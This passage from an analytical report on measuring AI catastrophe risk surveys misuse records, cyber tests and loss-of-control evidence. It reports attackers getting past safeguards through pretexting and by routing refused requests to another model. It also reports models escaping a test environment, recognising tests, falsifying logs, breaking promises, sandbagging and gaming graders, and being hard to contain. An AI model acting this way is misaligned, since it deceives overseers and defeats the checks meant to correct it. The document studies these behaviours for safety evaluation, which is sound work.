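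Any undisclosed break-ins would strengthen this argument, because they could only make the record worse, but a clean record may be missing the reports that matter. When a record seems to refute a claim, the main danger is false reports. Many entries in the AI Incident Database describe what someone "allegedly" or "reportedly" did, but here the developers disclosed the break-ins themselves. A fair test would still require developers to state their claims in advance, so that critics couldn't choose a claim to fit whatever had gone wrong.

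The break-ins can undermine the reasons for believing that the annual risk of catastrophe is below 1%, though they do not refute the claim itself. A developer might argue that a dangerous model could not leave its test environment, and that staff would quickly notice if it did. At OpenAI, a model did get out, and staff did not notice quickly. The company can fix the flaw, improve its monitoring and make the same argument again, but it would have almost no record to show that the new safeguards work.

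## Field misuse data

Field misuse data are records of real attempts to use deployed models for harm, and developers hold most of them. Most people who misuse a model never appear in an incident database because nobody outside notices what they did. The developer is more likely to notice, since it can usually read what they typed. These records could help show how many people try to cause harm with a model and how far they get, which uplift trials don't show.

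### What a developer sees

Classifiers screen conversations and flag or block requests that look dangerous. Staff investigate some of the flagged accounts, search for others run by the same people, and ban the accounts they can link. Sometimes they find stolen files or a victim's name in the conversations and can warn the victim.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed.

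Other misuse was hard to detect from individual conversations. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as thousands of people and talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, with no sign that the studio was charging users who thought they had met a human. A Russian buyer of military goods used Claude to find suppliers and ask for quotes, and each request seemed routine.

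### Two espionage campaigns

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case, involving a group that the company believed was working for the Chinese state. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss. Its members got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for a cybersecurity firm that was testing its clients' defences.

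Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself. That share is different from uplift, because a state-backed group might have broken into the same organisations with human hackers, only more slowly and at greater cost. Claude also exaggerated some findings, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the group had to check them.

The intruders got into a small number of their targets. Piscitello's *AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign* quotes Anthropic's description of these as "confirmed high-value targets". National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations. Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders cannot tell how much damage the theft did.

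The September 2026 report gives more detail about the damage done by a Russian espionage group, which targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government agency alone. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malicious software and, if so, rewrote the software until they no longer recognised it. Defenders could previously slow such a group down by learning to recognise its tools.

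### Influence operations

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts the company banned. The accounts came from Russia, and their users promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

The model's contribution is clearer in an operation described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). The operators posed as people in the United States and as Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the country. ChatGPT wrote social media content for them, but much of its help was routine office work. They asked it for code to automate their logins and had it format data for spreadsheets and polish their work reports. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), such operators typically combine AI with older tools, including websites and social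 media accounts.

It is harder to tell what harm followed. The number of posts measures what the operators produced, but researchers would need surveys or experiments to find out whether any readers changed their minds.

### Biological research

Anthropic's September report also includes five biological cases. Anthropic says it knows of no other private company that has published evidence of this kind.

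In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could help it spread and evade the immune system. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated. It traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

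Claude seems to have contributed little to the science. The classifier blocked every exchange about the application, although Claude later helped edit some of the group's research papers. Claude also wrote much of the code that the platform used to send refused requests to a competitor's model. The developer had described this to Claude as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

Anthropic reports no harm from the work and does not claim that the scientists intended any. Similar research can help people develop vaccines. The company banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days.

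In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models confined this work to its weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that Claude mostly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design. That estimate is an expert's opinion without a control group, like some of the uplift estimates discussed earlier.

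### One count, many possible totals

Let A be the number of attempts at misuse in a year and d the probability that the developer detects any one of them. The number of detected cases, D, will on average be

D = A × d.

A threat report can at best reveal D. Suppose a developer reports 20 operations in a year.

| Probability of detection | Attempts implied | Attempts missed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 | 5 |
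| 20% | 100 | 80 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 980 |

Trends are as ambiguous here as in the public incident databases. If the developer reports 40 operations the next year, the number of attempts may have doubled, or the developer may have become twice as likely to catch each one.

The formula also assumes that every detected case is real misuse, which is doubtful in biology. Suppose a million people ask a model about biology and 10 of them want to cause harm. A detector that catches nine of the 10 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will flag about 1,009 people, fewer than 1% of whom want to cause harm. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

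Investigators may not be able to tell what the research is for, even if they read the conversations more carefully. Anthropic points out that thousands of scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed their work was basic or defensive research. A scientist in a similar programme today could describe the work honestly to a model and still mislead the investigators.

### How to measure detection

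Developers could estimate d by hiring people to imitate attackers from ordinary accounts, without telling the staff who look for misuse. If the staff caught 30 of 40 imitators, d would be about 75%, with a 95% interval from 60% to 86%. Twenty detected operations would then imply roughly 23 to 33 attempts. But the estimate would be reliable only if the imitators behaved like real attackers, and a developer can only tell them to use tricks it already knows about.

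Two organisations that search separately could also compare their lists. Suppose a developer finds n₁ of the attacks that used its model, a security company finds n₂ of them, and m attacks appear on both lists. If the searches are independent, the developer should have found the same share of the security company's cases as of all N attacks. So m/n₂ ≈ n₁/N, which gives

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

If one list has 40 attacks and another has 30, an overlap of 24 implies 50 attacks in total, and an overlap of 3 implies 400. Ecologists use the same method to count fish.

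Some attackers are easier for everyone to find, which makes the estimate too low. If there are 100 careless attackers and 400 careful ones, and each organisation finds half of the careless and 2% of the careful, each list will have 58 names, with about 25 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 135, when the true number is 500.

Real lists sometimes overlap. In July 2026 Microsoft described a method of attacking guests through hotel Wi-Fi, and Anthropic later reported that the Russian espionage group had used it. But one match is not enough to calculate with. These companies also share intelligence, and if one company's warning leads another to a case, their searches are no longer independent.

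A third approach starts with the victims. They see the intrusion but not the model behind it, so police could examine the computers of hackers they arrest, identify those who had used a particular model, and ask its developer how many it had already flagged. The fraction flagged would give a direct estimate of d without needing to know A. This estimate would probably be too high, because people who get caught by the police tend to be careless in other ways too.

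### Models and users out of sight

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where the developer can't see how it is used, so d is zero. The Decoder notes that monitoring and limits on users depend on controlling access, so they can't reliably carry over to such models. In tests of hacking ability published in 2026, the AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

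If w is the share of attempts made on monitored models, the formula becomes D = A × w × d. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a year and developers detect 20% of those they can observe. If 90% of attackers use monitored models, developers will find 180 cases. If that share falls to 30%, they will find 60. Misuse would appear to have fallen by two thirds, although the attackers had only moved to models with weaker safeguards.

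Attackers can also split their work between AI providers. The platform that served the virologists did this automatically, and its developer ran a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude instead of the more permissive model. Some business customers have agreements that the AI provider will keep no record of their conversations, and the platform used such a service to hide what its users asked. Resellers make it hard even to count users. One account served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

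The strongest models hardly appear in these records. Apart from one attempt to copy a model, none of the misuse cases in Anthropic's report involved its Fable or Mythos models. Strict safeguards probably explain part of this, as the bird flu case suggests, and restricted access to Mythos probably does too. People misusing the strongest models may also be better at hiding. Most of the field evidence concerns weaker models than the ones whose danger developers are trying to judge.

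### What companies choose to publish

Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones, so readers can't use them to estimate how common any type of misuse is. Companies also choose their own categories, so nobody can add up the figures from different reports. Google, for instance, has published a tracker of attempts to copy AI models, while Anthropic treats such attempts as one of seven areas of harm.

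Publishing misuse cases also affects a company's reputation. A developer may want to leave out its failures, but an alarming case can advertise how powerful its models are. WDBO, an American radio station, reported that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that the company makes claims that "cannot be verified". Anthropic did include some embarrassing details, such as the banned operator's quick return.

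Developers could make these reports more useful by publishing the same figures every few months, including how many accounts they investigated and how many planted test cases they caught. An outside auditor could also read a random sample of the unpublished cases. The reporting laws discussed earlier would not provide this information, because they mostly cover harm that has already happened.

### Cyber tests and real attacks

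Cyberattacks are common and most are far from catastrophic, so researchers can compare what models do in tests with what attackers do in real networks.

The most demanding test so far is Zero Energy, a simulated company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. Earlier networks of this kind contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but this one did not. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, with their cyber safeguards turned off. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

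| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which puts the 95% lower bound on its success rate at about 78%. But this bound applies only to Zero Energy, because the institute repeated the test on one network instead of testing different ones.

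The network also differed from a real company's. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that it was smaller than most and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error gave the models more internal access than the institute had intended, as though an attacker had already got partway in. Automated security controls were running, but no security staff were watching for or responding to intruders.

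Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has been tracking real attacks. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, officials still saw no such rise in the exploitation of software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These statements may be compatible, because attackers could have started using AI for attacks they would have made anyway, and victims may have taken weeks to recognise and report them.

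| | Zero Energy | Attacks described by the NCSC |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OpenAI's newest, without cyber safeguards | Cheap open-weight models, or access from illegal resellers |
| Weaknesses | None planted, so the models did original research | Familiar ones, nearly all preventable by good practice |
| Defenders | Automated controls only | Real organisations, which can easily detect the noisy attacks |
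| Result | Network compromised in every completed run by the two Astra models | Incidents in several sectors, with no known success rate |

Both the test and the field evidence show that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper, and the speeds are roughly similar. In one criminal case in Anthropic's report, an attacker went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. But the field evidence does not yet confirm that attackers are doing the original research that impressed the institute, perhaps because they mostly use weaker models and easier methods still work.

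The absence of defenders could matter a great deal. Suppose security staff have a 10% chance of noticing an intruder in any given hour. The intruder's chance of staying unnoticed for t hours is then 0.9ᵗ. That is about 1% at GPT-6 Astra's median time, 20% at GPT-6.2 Astra's median time, and 57% at GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest time of 5 hours and 18 minutes. Both models have perfect scores on Zero Energy, yet they could pose very different threats to a company with alert staff. The 10% is an invented figure, and a model that knew people were watching might work more slowly and quietly.

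Defenders sometimes stop AI intruders, as Hugging Face did with OpenAI's models in July. Well-secured targets can also withstand attacks without anyone responding. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a study by the security firm Irregular using real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges and none in the most difficult category.

To link test results to field data, researchers could run the models that attackers use through simulated networks with security staff on duty, then check whether the models that do best there also do the most damage in real attacks. The number of attacks would be a poor measure of a model's ability, because attackers may choose a model for its price or its lack of safeguards. A better measure would be how often and how quickly attacks succeed, which requires victims and investigators to report failed attacks too.

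### Why biology offers no such comparison

Serious attempts at a biological attack are so rare that researchers could not make this comparison even if developers detected every one. Anthropic's five cases include no known attack. If a model doubled the success rate of serious attempts from 5% to 10%, researchers would need to observe about 430 attempts with the model and 430 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the formula used earlier for the Active Site trial.

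Data on lesser harms doesn't help much in estimating catastrophic risk either. Stealing customer records takes many of the skills needed to attack a power company, but small biological attacks don't happen often enough for us to learn about large ones from them. Accidental laboratory infections are more common, though they can't be used to estimate how often someone with bad intentions would succeed.

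Field data on biological misuse can still correct mistaken assumptions about safeguards. The chikungunya platform was back within days of being banned, so developers can't assume that bans will keep a group away. The platform's users could also get their answers from a competitor, so one developer's refusals may not stop them.

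## Loss of control: when the system may recognise the test

An AI system could act against its operators' intentions without any human attacker. Uplift trials can't measure this risk, because there is nobody to assign at random to work with or without the model. Misuse records barely cover it either, since developers compile them by looking for people with bad intentions.

Timing makes the problem worse, because a model with an aim that its operators would block has a reason to behave well until it could succeed. Its record might show no bad behaviour before the catastrophe. By contrast, a model that explains cell culture well in a trial will probably explain it just as well to an attacker.

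Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* why loss of control is harder to test for than misuse. To judge misuse, testers have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous abilities out of a model. But a system acting by itself might use abilities that every tester has missed. For example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one kind in a standard test. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

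### The argument from test recognition

The case against relying on good behaviour in tests has three premises:

1. A test differs detectably from a situation in which the system could really cause a catastrophe.
2. The system can detect the difference.
3. The system's behaviour depends on whether it does.

If all three are true, good behaviour in tests may not carry over to the real situation. That doesn't mean the system is dangerous, because a trustworthy system would pass the same tests.

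For catastrophes, the first premise is almost unavoidable. Testers can put a model in a "honeypot", a situation in which it appears able to do harm unnoticed, and make it more convincing by copying the tools and files the model uses at work. But if the model really could cause a catastrophe, the testers would be running the risk they wanted to measure. The boundary between the test and the real world can fail by accident, as it did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, though the harm they could have done there fell far short of catastrophe.

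### How often models notice a test

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traces how OpenAI's o3 model came to remark on being tested. It examines part of o3's capability training, before any safety training. During this period, the share of samples in which the model's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developer intends. The share stayed at zero in capability tests, so the model was not making the remark in every kind of test.

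Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 adds that a model can be aware of a test without writing about it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, reports that researchers examined activity inside Claude Mythos Preview and found signs in about 29% of transcripts that it was considering whether it was in a test.

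Mythos Preview's clearest written remarks about being tested came mainly in extreme scenarios, such as one in which the model learns that a misaligned AI has stolen it, or in scenarios that openly suggested a test. The tests closest to loss of control may therefore be among the easiest for the model to recognise.

A model may suspect that it is being tested and still misunderstand the test. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour. In about 70% of samples from one of its tests for deliberate underperformance, a model was completely wrong about what the testers were measuring, Forkast reports. OpenAI found little sign that models recognise real use. It confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's turns, and the models did not show awareness of the real setting in any of those cases.

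These mistakes weaken the second premise for current models, but a dangerous model would not need to recognise every test. It could behave well whenever it was unsure. The more important figure is how often a model is right when it concludes that an opportunity is real, and error rates on ordinary tests don't measure that.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

OpenAI reports that the released o3 sometimes wrote that a task looked like a test of alignment, and that this affected how often it misbehaved, but the relationship is not simple. The table compares o3 late in its capability training with the released version. "Metagaming" is OpenAI's term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario.

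| Test | Metagaming, late training | Metagaming, release | Misbehaviour, late training | Misbehaviour, release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid penalties | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming to avoid restrictions | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

o3's seemingly excellent improvement on log falsification may mean that the model learned to behave well for the right reasons, or that it learned not to write down its reasoning about the grader. OpenAI says it is still working on ways to tell these apart. In another test, reasoning about oversight increased during training, while the rate of misbehaviour ended about where it started.

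Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. A model might detect an alignment test but wrongly infer that obeying a dangerous instruction will score well. So some bad behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use either.

### What a clean result is still worth

Barnett and Thiergart say honeypots can "never provide robust evidence of alignment". That seems too strong for a model that recognises only some of its tests. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and otherwise misbehaves with probability p. If it recognises a share r of n independent tests, only n(1 − r) of them provide information about p. By the rule of three, a clean result gives an upper bound of roughly

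p ≤ 3 / [n(1 − r)].

| Share of 1,000 clean tests recognised | Informative tests | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 29% | 710 | 0.4% |
| 90% | 100 | 3% |
| 99% | 10 | 26% |
| All | 0 | No bound |

Recognising 29% of the tests would hardly affect the result, but recognising 99% would ruin it. Developers don't know this share, r, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. The bound also applies only to situations like the tests that the model failed to recognise. If it recognises every extreme scenario, the bound does not cover such scenarios, even after a thousand clean results on mundane ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes the general point that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

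### Misbehaviour in ordinary and internal use

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by monitoring what models do in real use. OpenAI now monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use for outside customers, as it already did inside the company, although this takes significant computing power. But Astra's written reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a lack of alerts is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it used to be.

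Observed misbehaviour can change a company's risk estimate even when no catastrophe has occurred. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

Most known misbehaviour has a narrower aim than taking control. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes models that write the expected answers into their code or play down problems to score well. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence*, notes that the models that broke into Hugging Face had no political agenda. These cases show that models will sometimes pursue a score against their developers' wishes, but not how often they would try to take control, just as the number of falls at a refinery is a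 poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Ordinary work also offers few chances to take control, so good behaviour there leaves the third premise largely untested.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests the third premise more directly. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model that follows its developer's intentions and one that pursues the grader's approval behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell these models apart, the experiment made the grader's rewards conflict with the developer's intentions.

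They began with choices that have no right answer, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks in computer code. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader rewards double marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. Neither set showed a model acting on the information. Both copies then did the same coding tasks, and the researchers calculated

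gap = (rate of double marks when the grader wants them) − (rate when the leadership wants them).

A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader. The two parties' preferences must conflict because, in earlier attempts, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that other parties shared it. A model could then have followed the grader's taste to please its users.

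Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from o3's capability training, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, while results for conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little.

They then tried the method on honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

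| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint would have looked fairly honest if it had been tested only when it believed honesty was rewarded. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open-weight model, each to please a different known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). The method identified the right party on most tasks, but the version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of the four task sets. The method also worked on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests during separate training by Redwood Research. For one style choice, that model's average gap was 86 points,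 compared with 33 for the original model. These checks resemble animal studies in that the researchers knew the condition was present because they had caused it. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that a tendency produced by a little extra training may be shallower than one that develops over a long training run.

The rising trend comes from a single training run, and its checkpoints were not the version of o3 that people used. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reported that the effect did not replicate on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training. Olmo may not seek reward. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor set-up.

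The experiment is still the best evidence for the third premise, because the researchers changed the model's belief themselves instead of waiting for a model to mention it. Barnett and Thiergart complained that the field lacked even theoretical approaches to measuring such tendencies, and the experiment provides one for at least this tendency. But the belief it changed was about what earns a high score. To learn what a model would do with a chance to take control, researchers would have to make it falsely believe the chance was real, and a more capable model might notice that someone had planted the belief.

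### Which traits training favours

If researchers understood why training produces such tendencies, they might predict them before a test revealed them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average level of a trait. Let s be 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it does not, and let w be the answer's reward. In the simplest case, where each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward,

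change in the trait's share = Cov(w, s) / mean(w).

Cov(w, s), the covariance, is positive when answers with the trait tend to receive higher rewards. Suppose 10% of answers involve reasoning about the grader and receive an average reward of 0.6, while the rest receive 0.5. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. Dividing it by the mean reward of 0.51 shows that the share of answers with the trait rises by about 1.8 percentage points in one round. If the rewards stay the same, that share reaches about 81% after 20 rounds.

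The equation requires only that a trait correlate with reward, so it can spread without earning any reward itself if it tends to occur alongside something that does. The paper illustrates this with a simple artificial model that has 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward rule stayed the same throughout, and traits became more or less common depending on how they correlated with reward.

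Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward. Working out what the grader will reward can be reinforced on every kind of task, unlike a trick that works only on spreadsheets. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis, that sufficiently varied training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very unlikely at the start.

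Such a theory could give developers a warning while they can still change the training. It would help less with a tendency that appears only when a model could take control. If that opportunity never arises during training, the behaviour never affects the score, so training doesn't directly select against it. The tendency could still spread if it comes with a trait that earns reward.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from many samples

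A model may misbehave too rarely for anyone to see it in testing, but it will happen somewhere among billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to predict such cases from a much smaller sample. For each prompt, researchers estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. They can calculate the probability of a specific text from the model's output probabilities, so they can detect a one-in-a-million chance without a million attempts.

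The forecast depends on the most dangerous prompts in the sample. Let pₙ be the largest elicitation probability among n prompts. In simplified form, the method fits the curve

−ln pₙ = c × n⁻ᵏ

and extends it to larger n. Here c and k are constants estimated from the sample. Suppose the largest probability is one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts.

| Prompts | Largest elicitation probability | Basis |
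|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Invented measurement |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Invented measurement |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The paper found that its forecasts could predict unwanted behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, across up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. The method improves on counting tests without unwanted behaviour because it takes into account how close each prompt came to producing it.

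It works only if the prompts in use resemble those in the sample and the curve keeps its shape. Suppose a model behaves well while its chance of successfully taking control is below 90% and makes an attempt once the chance is higher. Every safe test falls below that threshold, so the fitted curve could be the same as for a model with no threshold. As with Worlds A and B, we could not distinguish the two models by taking more samples.

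### Reports about unreleased models

Public tests also miss the period before release. Barnett and Thiergart warned in 2024 that training a powerful misaligned model, or using it inside the company, could itself lead to loss of control. A test run after training might then be too late.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) suggests that this is now a practical concern. According to this Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. The sources say these models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future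 models for internal use only.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company. It also said it had delayed a recent model's training to improve security.

Axios published no test results, so outsiders can't tell how often containment failed or how serious the failures were. Still, a containment failure is better evidence than a clean test. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, but if it gets out of a sealed environment, the environment was not secure, whether or not the model thought it was being tested.

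### Which claims an observation could refute

| Claim | What would refute it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot get out of its test environment | One escape | Failed attempts by a model that is really trying |
| Its honesty does not depend on what it believes is rewarded | A large gap in a belief experiment | Small gaps, using a method that detects planted cases |
| It misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary tasks | Enough confirmed cases in monitored use | About 30,000 monitored tasks without one, if the monitor would have caught it |
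| It would not take control if it could | An attempt to do so, even one that was bound to fail | Good behaviour when it really could |

Researchers can refute the first three claims, or gather some evidence for them, without a catastrophe. They could safely refute the last one only if a model misjudged its chances and tried to take control too early. To confirm it, they would have to give the model a real opportunity to take control. Even if the model chose well once, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a bad choice would still be 95%.

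A developer can avoid depending on that claim by arguing that the model could not take control even if it tried. Testers can at least try to disprove this, but failing to find an ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it, as GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 100% showed.

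## Expert estimates, risk models and decisions without confirmation

Developers and governments have to make decisions about AI models while these gaps in the evidence remain. To help them, some researchers use the partial evidence to estimate the probability of catastrophe. They multiply estimated probabilities for each step that would lead to it, ask experts for a figure directly, or do both.

### A chain with one unobserved link

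All the inputs in this table are invented.

| Link | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| People who would like to cause mass harm | 300 | 300 |
| Share who make a serious attempt in a year | 1% | 2% |
| Share of attempts that succeed technically | 1% | 4% |
| Share of those successes that kill more than 1,000 people | 10% | 10% |
| **Expected catastrophes per year** | **0.003** | **0.024** |

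The model makes catastrophe eight times as likely, raising the rate from about one in 333 years to one in 42. An uplift trial could inform the third row, and misuse records could help a little with the second, but nobody has observed the share in the fourth. If that share could be anywhere from 3% to 30%, the rate with the model could be anywhere from one catastrophe in 139 years to one in 14. Even a perfect uplift trial would not reduce this tenfold uncertainty.

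The eightfold ratio does not depend on the fourth row if the AI model leaves that row unchanged. Chain models are therefore better at estimating how much an AI model multiplies a risk than how large the risk is. A regulator usually needs both estimates, because an eightfold increase may be tolerable if the initial risk is one in a billion but not if it is one in a hundred.

Usually several links are in doubt. Suppose each of the four has a tenfold range, the errors are independent, and they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Measured in powers of ten, the width of the combined range is

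√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2,

so the answer has a hundredfold range. Measuring one link perfectly would narrow it only to about 54-fold. If the same optimism or pessimism affects all four estimates, the widths add up directly and the range is ten-thousandfold.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current models treat their parameters as independent, usually without justification. Modelling the connections between them is laborious because five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45. A more detailed model may therefore contain more guesswork than a simple one.

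### A model of lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies a six-parameter chain to one scenario, in which one person or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. In a randomised trial, the AI system would have to enable an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza. It would also have to help people write attack plans that an expert panel rated satisfactory.

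Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates.

| | Annual chance of such an epidemic, baseline (90% interval) | If AI passes both tests (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Reviewers' medians | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

Righetti estimates that expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year in the AI scenario. The reviewers' median estimate rises from 2,000 to 8,000. The reviewers were responding to Righetti's analysis instead of building their own, so their broad agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be. Righetti's estimate for the AI scenario is also very uncertain, with the top of the interval almost 90 times the bottom.

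The attempt rate shows why the intervals are so wide. Righetti assumes that about 150,000 people have doctorates in laboratory biology, that 20% of them could make such a virus, and that about 0.3 per million of those would try in a given year. These figures imply about one attempt by this group every 110 years, so even a century of perfect records would barely test the assumed attempt rate.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's study

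Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked people for the probability directly. The Forecasting Research Institute study recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. They estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, first without conditions and then in various hypothetical situations. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' medians:

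| Situation | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals, and a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts judged that these would remove about nine tenths of the added risk, but nobody has measured how well the combined safeguards work. The study describes the safeguarded models as proprietary, so the 0.4% may not apply if attackers can download capable models.

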